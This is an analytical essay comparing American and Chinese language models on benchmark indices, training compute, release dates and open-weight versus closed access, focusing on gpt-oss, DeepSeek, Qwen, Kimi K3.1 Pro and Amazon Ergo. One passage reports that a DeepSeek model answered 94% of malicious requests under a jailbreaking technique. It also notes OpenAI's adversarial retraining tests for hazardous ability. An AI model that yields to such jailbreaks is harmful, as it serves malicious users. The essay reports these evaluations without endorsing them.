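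The Chinese model Qwen3-235B was probably more capable than gpt-oss-120b, but the scores don't establish by how much. The intervals overlap by almost 6 points, and the one for gpt-oss-120b is nearly 13 points wide. Artificial Analysis ranked the models in the same order at the time. In the passage that Willison quoted, Qwen3-235B scored 64 on its index and DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 59, with gpt-oss-120b below both.

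Qwen3-235B's lead over gpt-oss-120b doesn't show that Alibaba's engineers were better than OpenAI's. The April version of Qwen3-235B, with the same listed compute, scores 1.1 points below gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba then gained 6.1 points in three months by training the same model further, which put the July version ahead. An analyst who used the April version would have reported a small American lead. Because three months of work at one company reversed the result, the comparison can't tell us much about the two countries.

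The two companies also used their training compute differently. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token of text. This implies 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-235B and about 160 trillion for gpt-oss-120b. The second figure is best treated as an upper limit, since OpenAI says only "trillions" and some of the compute may have gone into reinforcement learning. Even so, OpenAI evidently gave a model with few active parameters a very long training run.

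That is an inefficient way to get the highest score from a given amount of training, but a good way to get a model that is cheap to run. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses less than a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-235B. When Artificial Analysis reported the scores, it also noted how much smaller gpt-oss-120b was than the two Chinese models ahead of it. Equal training compute is therefore only one fair basis for comparison, and comparing models that cost the same to run would favor gpt-oss.

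With about as much training compute as OpenAI used for gpt-oss, Alibaba made an open model that scored at least roughly as well. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the usual gap comes mainly from a large Chinese deficit in training skill, at least for models of this size. It doesn't show whether Alibaba could have used 13 times as much compute equally well, and a chip shortage would matter most at that scale. The compute figures would also leave out any help either company got from a larger model's outputs.

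### DeepSeek's scores beside gpt-oss and beside GPT-5

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models for the US government, published a comparison of American and DeepSeek models. It compared three open-weight DeepSeek models with the open-weight gpt-oss and three closed American models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

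The headline results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compare the best American model with DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three Chinese models. The American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

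The scores by domain can also be interpreted another way. NIST republished them that December in its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, with a column for each model. All figures here are percentages of tasks solved, except those in the last two columns, which are differences in percentage points.

| Domain and benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | V3.1 minus GPT-5 | V3.1 minus gpt-oss |
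|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | −28.9 | −5.5 |
| Hacking: Cybench | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | −33.5 | −9.5 |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | −8.2 | +12.2 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | −0.8 | +3.5 |
| Knowledge: MMMLU | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | −5.5 | +4.5 |
| Knowledge: GPQA | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | −7.6 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | −5.6 | +3.9 |
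| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | −14.3 | +4.7 |

DeepSeek V3.1 loses to GPT-5, OpenAI's closed model, on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 13 points. It beats gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, on six of the eight, and its average lead is just under 3 points. The change is most striking in software engineering, where V3.1 is 8 points behind GPT-5 and 12 points ahead of gpt-oss.

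Hacking is the exception, because V3.1 scores below even gpt-oss, the American open model, on the two hacking benchmarks. Open versus closed access therefore can't explain that difference, and training compute doesn't obviously explain it either. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 trillion trillion operations for the original DeepSeek-V3 and 4.2 trillion trillion for the later V3.2, so V3.1 probably used only a little less compute than gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss trails GPT-5 by almost 24 points on these benchmarks, so most of V3.1's 31-point average deficit against GPT-5 is still a gap between OpenAI's own models.

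#### The effort setting

DeepSeek's six wins may make it look slightly better than it is. The table does not list the size or reasoning effort of gpt-oss. The model's score of 77.7% on MMMLU, a knowledge test in 14 languages, is higher than any OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-20b and falls between the low-effort and medium-effort scores of gpt-oss-120b. Its GPQA score also falls between the 120b model's low-effort and medium-effort scores. CAISI therefore probably tested gpt-oss-120b at less than high effort, unless its testing setup produced lower scores than OpenAI's.

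OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b at 80.1% on GPQA at high effort, which would put it just ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 instead of 8 points behind. Its high-effort score of 81.3% on MMMLU would still leave it slightly behind. The two open models were probably close in most domains, with DeepSeek somewhat ahead outside hacking. None of the gpt-oss results support the description "trailing far behind".

#### What became of the result in the press

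News reports mostly kept the comparison with the best American model and dropped the qualification. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic outperformed DeepSeek in all tests, although gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, lost most of the tests shown here. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* extended the claim from DeepSeek to Chinese models in general. CAISI had tested only DeepSeek's models, and the best of them was not clearly China's best. Two months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on seven of the same eight benchmarks, losing only on Cybench.

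The cost finding has a similar problem. CAISI found that one American model did about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks at 35% lower cost. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5 mini, which is closed. This result is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it compares a Chinese open model with a small American closed one, even though CAISI also tested a small American open model.

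The security results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals), against 8% for the American reference models. Part of such a gap could come from the filters that a closed service can put around a model. OpenAI warns that people who run gpt-oss may need extra safeguards to match the protections in its paid products. NIST's summary gives only one figure for the American models, so it doesn't show whether gpt-oss resisted jailbreaking as well as the closed ones. OpenAI says gpt-oss performed comparably on internal safety tests. If it also did so under CAISI's jailbreaks, DeepSeek's weakness would have more to do with how the company trained its models than with the release of their weights.

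### Was gpt-oss ever meant to be OpenAI's best?

gpt-oss was plainly not the best open model OpenAI could have made, which is the natural objection to giving it so much weight. OpenAI designed the larger model to fit on one graphics processor and directed anyone who wanted more to its paid models. It also had an obvious commercial reason not to give away a model as good as GPT-5, which it was about to launch. On this view, the score of 140.8 reflects a business decision and is no evidence of how good an open model America could make.

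Safety may also have limited how strong a model OpenAI could release openly, because it can't withdraw published weights or stop people from retraining them. Before the release, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to see whether the model could reach the level of biological, chemical or hacking ability that it classes as high. The model did not, and OpenAI says the result informed its decision to publish. A much stronger model might have reached that level. In that case, limited ability would be part of what made open release possible, and the gap between the two OpenAI models could not be treated as an effect of openness.

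Other developers may not apply such a test. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a commentary on the release, argues that neither Meta nor DeepSeek visibly asks what malicious retraining could do before publishing a model. If so, the difference in caution is between companies and only partly between countries, since Meta is American.

The objection is right about ability, but it is weaker when comparing what people could download, because developers who wanted American weights in August 2025 could not download GPT-5. For them, gpt-oss-120b was an improvement, scoring almost 8 ECI points above Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released that April. Artificial Analysis called it the most intelligent American open-weight model but ranked it behind two Chinese ones. The US was therefore behind for anyone who needed an open model, regardless of what else OpenAI could have released. No American model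 was among the open-weight leaders until Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

gpt-oss was widely downloaded despite its lower score. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss must have had more than twice as many early downloads as R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The modest size of gpt-oss lowered its score on the index but probably helped its downloads, since far more people own hardware that can run it. For these users, its size may have been the main attraction.

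The objection that an open model from OpenAI is a poor guide to what the company can do also applies to Chinese models. An open model from Alibaba is a good guide to Alibaba's ability only if Alibaba has no better closed model.

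## Amazon Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro: the open-weight leaders of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a large model for programming and office work. Ergo immediately ranked second among open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published on 4 November. On 3 December, Raschka compared both with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.

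| Model | Country and access | Progress Index | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US, closed | 368 | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China, open-weight | 337 | 93 days |
| Ergo | US, open-weight | 323 | 177 days |

By this count, China's best open model was about three months ahead of the best US open model and about three months behind the best US closed model.

Ergo suits this comparison better than gpt-oss did, because it has more than nine times as many parameters and Amazon built it to compete with the strongest open models.

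### American open models between gpt-oss and Ergo

In the sixteen months before Ergo, American companies kept releasing open-weight models, but none came near the top. These releases included Nvidia's Nemotron models, Arcee's Trinity, Google's Gemma 4, Thinking Machines' Inkling, and Meta's Muse Spark Open. In Epoch AI's September scores, the best American open model available by May 2026 was Gemma 4 31B, which scored 8.6 ECI points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

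Amazon (2026) gives scores for several of the other models in its announcement of Ergo. Artificial Analysis ran the first test below, in which models carry out office tasks across simulated business software. Amazon ran the second, a programming test.

| Open-weight model | AutomationBench-AA | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 49.7 | 56.6 |
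| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 45.6 | 67.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The gap between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro is less than 4 points on both tests, while the next-best American model in this table trails Kimi by 24 points on the first and 11 on the second. Nemotron's very low scores probably reflect trouble with long sequences of tool use, since it did only moderately worse than the others on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work.

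### What Amazon and Moonshot released

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, like gpt-oss. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, each layer has 256 experts, from which a router picks eight for each token, and one more expert that processes every token. The model handles only text. Even the most compressed version needs four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, so few people will run it at home.

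Amazon's license lets anyone run, modify and redistribute Ergo, including commercially, subject to an acceptable use policy, as Business Standard reported. But companies that sell access to AI models need a separate agreement if their group earns over $20 million a year, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). Amazon also kept the training data and code private, so Ergo does not meet the stricter standard for open source.

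Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and accepts images as well as text, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, its download page, shows. It also comes with its own license. Moonshot made it by training the July model, Kimi K3, further. The results were uneven, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported from Artificial Analysis' tests:

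| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a command line) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office tasks) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 23% | 25% |
| Intelligence Index, October version | 44 | 55 |

Moonshot gained 11 index points in about three months, mostly on tests where a model has to act, check the result and try again. That put Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models, open or closed. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on office tasks (73% to 70%) but lost on Humanity's Last Exam (52% to 61%) and CritPt (25% to 32%).

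### Three months in each direction

Claude Fable 5 was the first closed model to reach Ergo's score, on 9 June, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's, on 1 September. The 84-day difference between the two open-weight models' lags is therefore the time between these two Anthropic releases.

The two leads of "about three months" differ in size. Fable 5.2 is 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 14 points above Ergo. Both leads are about three months because the closed frontier sped up. It rose by no more than about 14 points between June and September, then by about 31 in the following three months.

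On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while International Business Times gives 46.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 38 for Ergo. The overall American lead is therefore 18.4 points, and the Chinese lead among open models is 8.6. The Chinese lead is a little under half the American one on both indexes, but Artificial Analysis produces both, so this is weaker confirmation than a second tester's results would be.

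On the Progress Index, the usual comparison puts the United States 31 points ahead. If we split that gap using America's open models, access accounts for 45 points (368 − 323) and country for minus 14 (323 − 337). The signs are the same as in Epoch AI's scores for May, but China's lead among open models has shrunk relative to the usual gap. It was 80% to 140% of that gap in May, depending on the set of scores used, and about 45% in December. The ECI and the Progress Index are different scales, so these proportions are only roughly comparable. Part of the drop also comes from growth in the usual gap rather than from progress by American open models.

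Test scores may also understate how far Moonshot trails the closed frontier. Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. Shortly before that, the blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind, with six as a best guess. He noted that the published results used the model's maximum effort setting, with far more tokens than comparable tests of closed models typically use, and he suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical work. This is one writer's judgment, made when few people had been able to try the model. But the same concerns may apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with more training and improved mostly on the kind of task that developers can train for.

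### How far Ergo was behind Kimi K3.1 Pro

The 84-day figure also isn't the only way to measure the gap between the two open models.

| Method | Lag of Ergo behind Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Difference in lags, each on the model's release day (175 − 64) | 111 days |
| Difference in lags on 3 December (177 − 93) | 84 days |
| Time from the first Chinese open model above Ergo's score to Ergo's release | 27 days |

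The first comparison is poor because it uses an earlier reading for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for the other model, which favors Kimi.

The last one applies the usual definition of a backward-looking lag to the two open frontiers. No Chinese open model had reached Ergo's level before Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the best open-weight models scored 32 when Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index on 28 October. Ergo later scored 38. Kimi K3 must also have scored below Ergo on the Progress Index, because a closed model matched Kimi K3 in the spring and no closed model reached Ergo's score until June.

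America's open models were therefore only four weeks behind China's on the day Ergo came out. The 84 days are how long the closed frontier took to cover the 14-point gap between the two. That is a reasonable way to express the size of the gap, but a bad way to estimate how recently Amazon would have been in the lead, because Ergo would have been the best open model in the world if Amazon had published it in October.

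### Dating by announcement or by weights

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and offered it from that day through its own apps and a paid online service. The company released the weights twelve days later. Until then, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a Chinese closed model by the definition used here.

When Kimi K3.1 Pro was announced, it was only 52 days behind Fable 5.1. Raschka uses the date of the weights for open models and the date of public availability for closed ones. This suits someone waiting to download a model. In a comparison of countries, however, it adds twelve days to China's lag, even though the public could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way as Fable 5.1 by 23 October. The choice of date doesn't affect Ergo, because Amazon released the weights and the paid service together.

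Twelve days is short compared with a lag of three months, but a comparison made in that time could be badly wrong. On 28 October, the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the new index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The gap between open and closed models was 12 points if Kimi counted as open and 26 if only models with published weights did. The gap between American and Chinese models was 12 points either way. Artificial Analysis marked Kimi as having "weights not yet released", so readers could decide whether to count it as open.

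### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it and 46 five days later, because a new version of the index used harder tests. The gap between the best open model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 attributed the wider gap largely to tests with private questions or hidden answers. These now made up 60% of the index, so developers could gain less from training on public questions.

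The component scores don't support that very well. IT之家 singles out the gaps on HLE-Diamond, a selection of expert questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science as the starkest, and Artificial Analysis lists neither test as private. On HLE-Diamond, which counts for 10% of the index, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37%, which adds 3.1 points to the gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15%, Kimi scored 34% and Amazon measured Opus 5.5 at 61%, which adds about 4 more. These two public tests account for roughly 7 of the 12 points. Private questions may explain some of the remainder, but the new index also gives more weight to science, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is weakest.

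Kimi's lag in months therefore depends on how much of the index is science, even if everyone agrees on the dates. By late November the 12-point gap had also grown to more than 18 points, this time because Anthropic had released a better model.

### Amazon's own tests

Amazon published twelve results for Ergo, three of them from its private FMR-Bench. The tasks in FMR-Bench come from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design, and Amazon says it kept them out of training. The last column gives the best score among five closed American models.

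| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench: AI SWE (software engineering) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| FMR-Bench: Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 |
| FMR-Bench: Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 |
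| FrontierML | 24.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (Elo rating) | 1615 | 1672 | 1797 |

Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine others. Amazon calls its held-out tasks the most objective measure of the model, and they do have an advantage. If Kimi's scores on public tests are partly the result of training for those tests, one would expect its lead to disappear on private ones.

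But Amazon wrote the test, and a company can favor its own model without training on the questions. A model built for Amazon's kind of work will tend to do well on tasks from Amazon's businesses. Amazon's engineers can also use scores on a private test to choose between versions of their model, which Moonshot could not do. Nobody outside Amazon can check how much these advantages helped.

Amazon doesn't appear to have handicapped Kimi in general. It measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Moonshot reported 65.7% and Artificial Analysis 67%. That shortfall of 2 to 4 points is small compared with Kimi's 17-point lead over Ergo on the test. But Ergo leads by only 6.8 points on AI SWE, so even a setup that put Kimi at a modest disadvantage would matter there.

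The private results are more useful for comparing open models with closed ones, because the differences are too large for such doubts to matter. On Ultra Long Horizon, Fable 5.2 solved 72.6% of tasks, Ergo 20.5% and Kimi 13.1%. On DeepSWE, by contrast, Kimi scored higher than all five closed models. DeepSWE alone would suggest that China had caught up and that America's open models almost had. Kimi probably scored so well because DeepSWE is easier, rather than because its questions leaked, since the public FrontierSWE v2 and ProgramBench also show gaps of about 40 points or more.

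ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) quotes Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division, as saying Ergo is "in the mix on the frontier". That is fair among open models, but Ergo's score of 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is close to the 36 of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small closed model. The best American open model was also level with a small closed model in August 2025, when gpt-oss-120b matched GPT-5 nano.

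### Text prediction before specialized training

Amazon also compared the models on a more basic skill, predicting text. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it to follow instructions and use tools. To test a base model, one gives it unfamiliar text and records the probability p it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), so a lower loss means better prediction. Averaging per byte of text rather than per token makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

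Mint reported that Ergo's base model had a loss of 0.1559 nats per byte on computer code that Amazon had kept out of training, against 0.1564 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because nats are based on natural logarithms, these losses correspond to average probabilities per byte (geometric means) of e^(−0.1559), or 85.56%, and e^(−0.1564), or 85.52%. The losses differ by 0.3%, close enough to call a tie.

If that is right, Amazon's model predicts code as well as Moonshot's at less than half the size. Amazon also estimated that, on held-out code, its method used computing power 19.6 times as efficiently as the one behind Moonshot's older Kimi K2 base model. The tie should be treated with caution because Mint gives the second loss for Kimi K3.1 Pro itself. If Amazon measured the finished model, Moonshot's later training may have made it slightly worse at plain prediction, and Moonshot's base model could be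 ahead.

A tie would mean that much of Kimi's lead over Ergo in programming comes from the later stages of training. The history of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this. The original Kimi K3 scored only 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with Ergo's 46% in Amazon's run. Moonshot raised Kimi above Ergo's level with three months of further training, without making the model larger. Amazon could in principle do the same, though the test covers only code and doesn't explain Kimi's lead in science.

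The tie also does not mean that Amazon's base model is near the closed frontier. thezvi judged Kimi K3 to be further behind the closed models in this first stage than in the later ones, so Amazon's base model may simply be as far behind Anthropic's as Moonshot's is.

### Is open against open a comparison of like with like?

Comparing Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro removes the difference in access but introduces a selection problem, because companies choose whether to publish their weights. Moonshot, one of China's strongest AI developers, publishes the weights of its leading model, while Amazon is not among the strongest American developers. Amazon spent 11 months building the infrastructure for Ergo from scratch, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026), and calls the model a first step. Anthropic, whose models set all the dates in Raschka's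 comparison, appears there only with closed models.

By Raschka's figures, if Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.1, the best American open-weight model would be about level with the best Chinese one. If it published the weights of Fable 5.2, the United States would go from 14 points behind to 31 points ahead, although no American model would have improved. Because one company's commercial decision can reverse the open-weight gap, the gap is a poor measure of what the two countries' engineers can do.

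Meta is a real example of such a decision. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1-405B, which was 71 days behind the closed frontier on the Progress Index. Of the Chinese releases that Raschka discusses, only Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer on its release day, at 64 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. By October 2026 Meta was selling its stronger model, Muse Wonder, and its open model was Muse Spark Open, which trails even Ergo on eleven of Amazon's twelve tests. US open models were closer to the frontier in 2024 partly because a leading US company was releasing the weights of its best model.

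There is still a good case for the comparison. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines can run Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro but not Fable 5.2, so the comparison covers the models it can use. The comparison is also technically cleaner, because both scores come from weights that anyone can run and test, without the fallback models that a closed service may use. Both companies also accept that rivals can study their work and that nobody can recall a published model. If a country's best companies refuse those terms, its open models really are weaker.

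The companies have different reasons for accepting them, however. Amazon makes money from cloud computing and chips whether or not it charges for a model, and International Business Times reports that analysts see Ergo as a way to increase demand for both. The license fits that explanation, because it lets most businesses use Ergo freely but requires larger companies to make a deal with Amazon if they want to sell access to it in competition with Amazon's cloud. Anthropic has no comparable business that would benefit if it gave away Fable.

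One way to test a national lead is to remove the leading company and see whether the lead remains. Without Anthropic, America would still be comfortably ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro because of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which topped the Intelligence Index until Fable 5.2 passed it and so probably scored at least the 58 that Opus 5.5 had scored in October. China would lose its lead among open models without Moonshot, because Amazon's Ergo is second. Consistent with that ranking, Ergo beat Z.ai's GLM 5.3, another strong Chinese open model, on eleven of Amazon's twelve tests.

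In December 2026, China's lead among open models came from one company, and its lead over Ergo was only a month old. The lead had been much broader in the spring, when three Chinese companies took turns at the top of the open ranking and no American model came near them. Mediasat reports that Amazon plans to train larger and more capable models. If Amazon sells the next one instead of publishing it, the American open score will stay at 323 until another American company beats it, even if Amazon's unpublished models improve.

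## Qwen-Max and other Chinese models whose weights are not released

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, but the company has usually withheld the weights of the largest ones, which it sells as a paid service under the name Max. Baidu and Tencent do the same with their flagship language models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers its Seed models through its own apps and cloud. If one of these closed models is better than China's best open one, the usual comparison, which relies on China's open models, overstates the American lead.

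This seldom happened on independent indices up to the summer of 2026, and the margins were small when it did. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released in November 2026, has a clearer lead, at least in web development. ByteDance is the main unknown because its models have no ECI score.

### The main closed models

| Available from | Model | Developer | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | ECI 144.9 |
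| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Alibaba | Intelligence Index 40 |
| February 2026 | Seed2.0 Pro | ByteDance | no ECI score |
| 31 March 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | ECI 149.1 |
| by April 2026 | GLM-5-Turbo | Z.ai | no ECI score |
| by April 2026 | ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | no ECI score |
| by April 2026 | Hunyuan | Tencent | no ECI score |
| 20 April 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | Alibaba | ECI 150.2 |
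| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | ECI 153.2 |
| 23 June 2026 | Seed 2.1 Pro | ByteDance | no ECI score |
| September 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max (0902) | Alibaba | Intelligence Index 34 |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 1751 in Arena's front-end ranking |

The ECI score for Qwen3.7-Max comes from Epoch AI's August table, and the other ECI scores come from its May table. The two Intelligence Index scores are from different versions of the index, so they can't be compared.

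*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top Qwen models private since late 2025, so it is reasonable to count Qwen 3.6 Max Preview as closed.

### Closed against open within China

The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported that Qwen3-Max had over a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, making it the largest model Alibaba had made. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, Alibaba used about three times as much computing power to train it as it had used for Qwen3-235B, an earlier open model. Yet on the day it came out, Qwen3-Max scored 0.9 ECI points below Qwen3-235B. By December, the open models Kimi K2 Thinking (145.6) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) had also scored higher than Qwen3-Max.

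This comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI scored the version that answers without a long stretch of reasoning first, while all three of the open models reason. The results on single tests in Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* fit that explanation:

| Test | Qwen3-Max (closed) | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 (open) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (recall of facts) | 49% | 40% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73% | 80% |
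| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 73% | 87% |

The larger closed model was better at recalling facts but worse than the smaller open one at problems that take many steps. Alibaba was still training a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max at the time.

That version, released in January 2026, still scored below open-weight Chinese models. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gives it a score of 40, compared with 42 for both DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and 47 for Kimi K2.5. So the missing reasoning step doesn't fully explain why Alibaba's closed flagship trailed.

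China's closed models caught up with its open ones in the spring. On 20 April Alibaba released the closed Qwen 3.6 Max Preview and Moonshot released the open Kimi K2.6, and their scores were too close to rank. A month later Qwen3.7-Max took the lead among Chinese models. Epoch AI's August scores put it 1.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, which is about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's pace. On 16 June Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 cut the lead to half a point.

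Whether Qwen3.7-Max was still China's best model after that depends on the index. The ECI ranks it above GLM-5.2, but in August The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reported that it scored 46 on the Intelligence Index and GLM-5.2 scored 51. By the end of the summer, the highest-scoring Chinese model on each index was open-weight. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same version of the Intelligence Index, and Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's next flagship and also open-weight, scored 56.

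Alibaba then kept the September update of Qwen3.8-Max closed. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the update at 34 on the newest version of the index, where the best open-weight model had scored 32 in late October. This small lead lasted only until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba says that Qwen4-Max beats Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. It did not publish the weights but promised smaller open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

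The Epoch AI tables of May, August and September all predate the model. Independent evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. The ratings below are for front-end development (building the visible part of websites and apps) and come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the week to 22 November.

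| Model | Country and access | Front-end rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US, closed | 1824 ± 16 |
| Qwen4-Max | China, closed | 1751 ± 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China, open-weight | 1683 ± 9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (0902) | China, closed | 1674 ± 6 |

Fable 5.2 is 141 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it should win 69% of their contests. It is 73 points above Qwen4-Max and should win 60% of those contests. The usual comparison, with Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly doubles the American lead here, and the difference is well outside the margins of error. Qwen4-Max is also within the margin of error of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (1766), which entered the ranking in the same week.

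Arena's general ranking shows nothing similar, but it didn't yet include Qwen4-Max. Its top Chinese models were Kimi K3 (1488), Qwen3.8-Max (1484) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1482), whose scores were too close to rank them.

The result comes from only a few thousand votes on web pages. These votes record what people like, as IT之家 warns, and a good-looking page can still have incorrect code. A gap in one skill also may not hold for an index as a whole. I still think the result is the best evidence so far that a closed Chinese model is well ahead of the open ones in at least one skill.

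### ByteDance's missing scores

Epoch AI's August scores include no model from ByteDance, Baidu or Tencent. Anyone can run the benchmarks that an ECI score requires on a model with public weights, but for a closed model, testers depend on the developer's service or reports.

ByteDance's own February 2026 figures for Seed2.0 Pro allow a rough check. *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*, an article in The Decoder, lists its scores on five coding tests alongside those of two closed American models from late 2025.

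| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 55.8 | 45.2 | 60.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | 49.4 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.5 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Multi-SWE-Bench | 45.2 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.9 | 48.4 | 55.4 |

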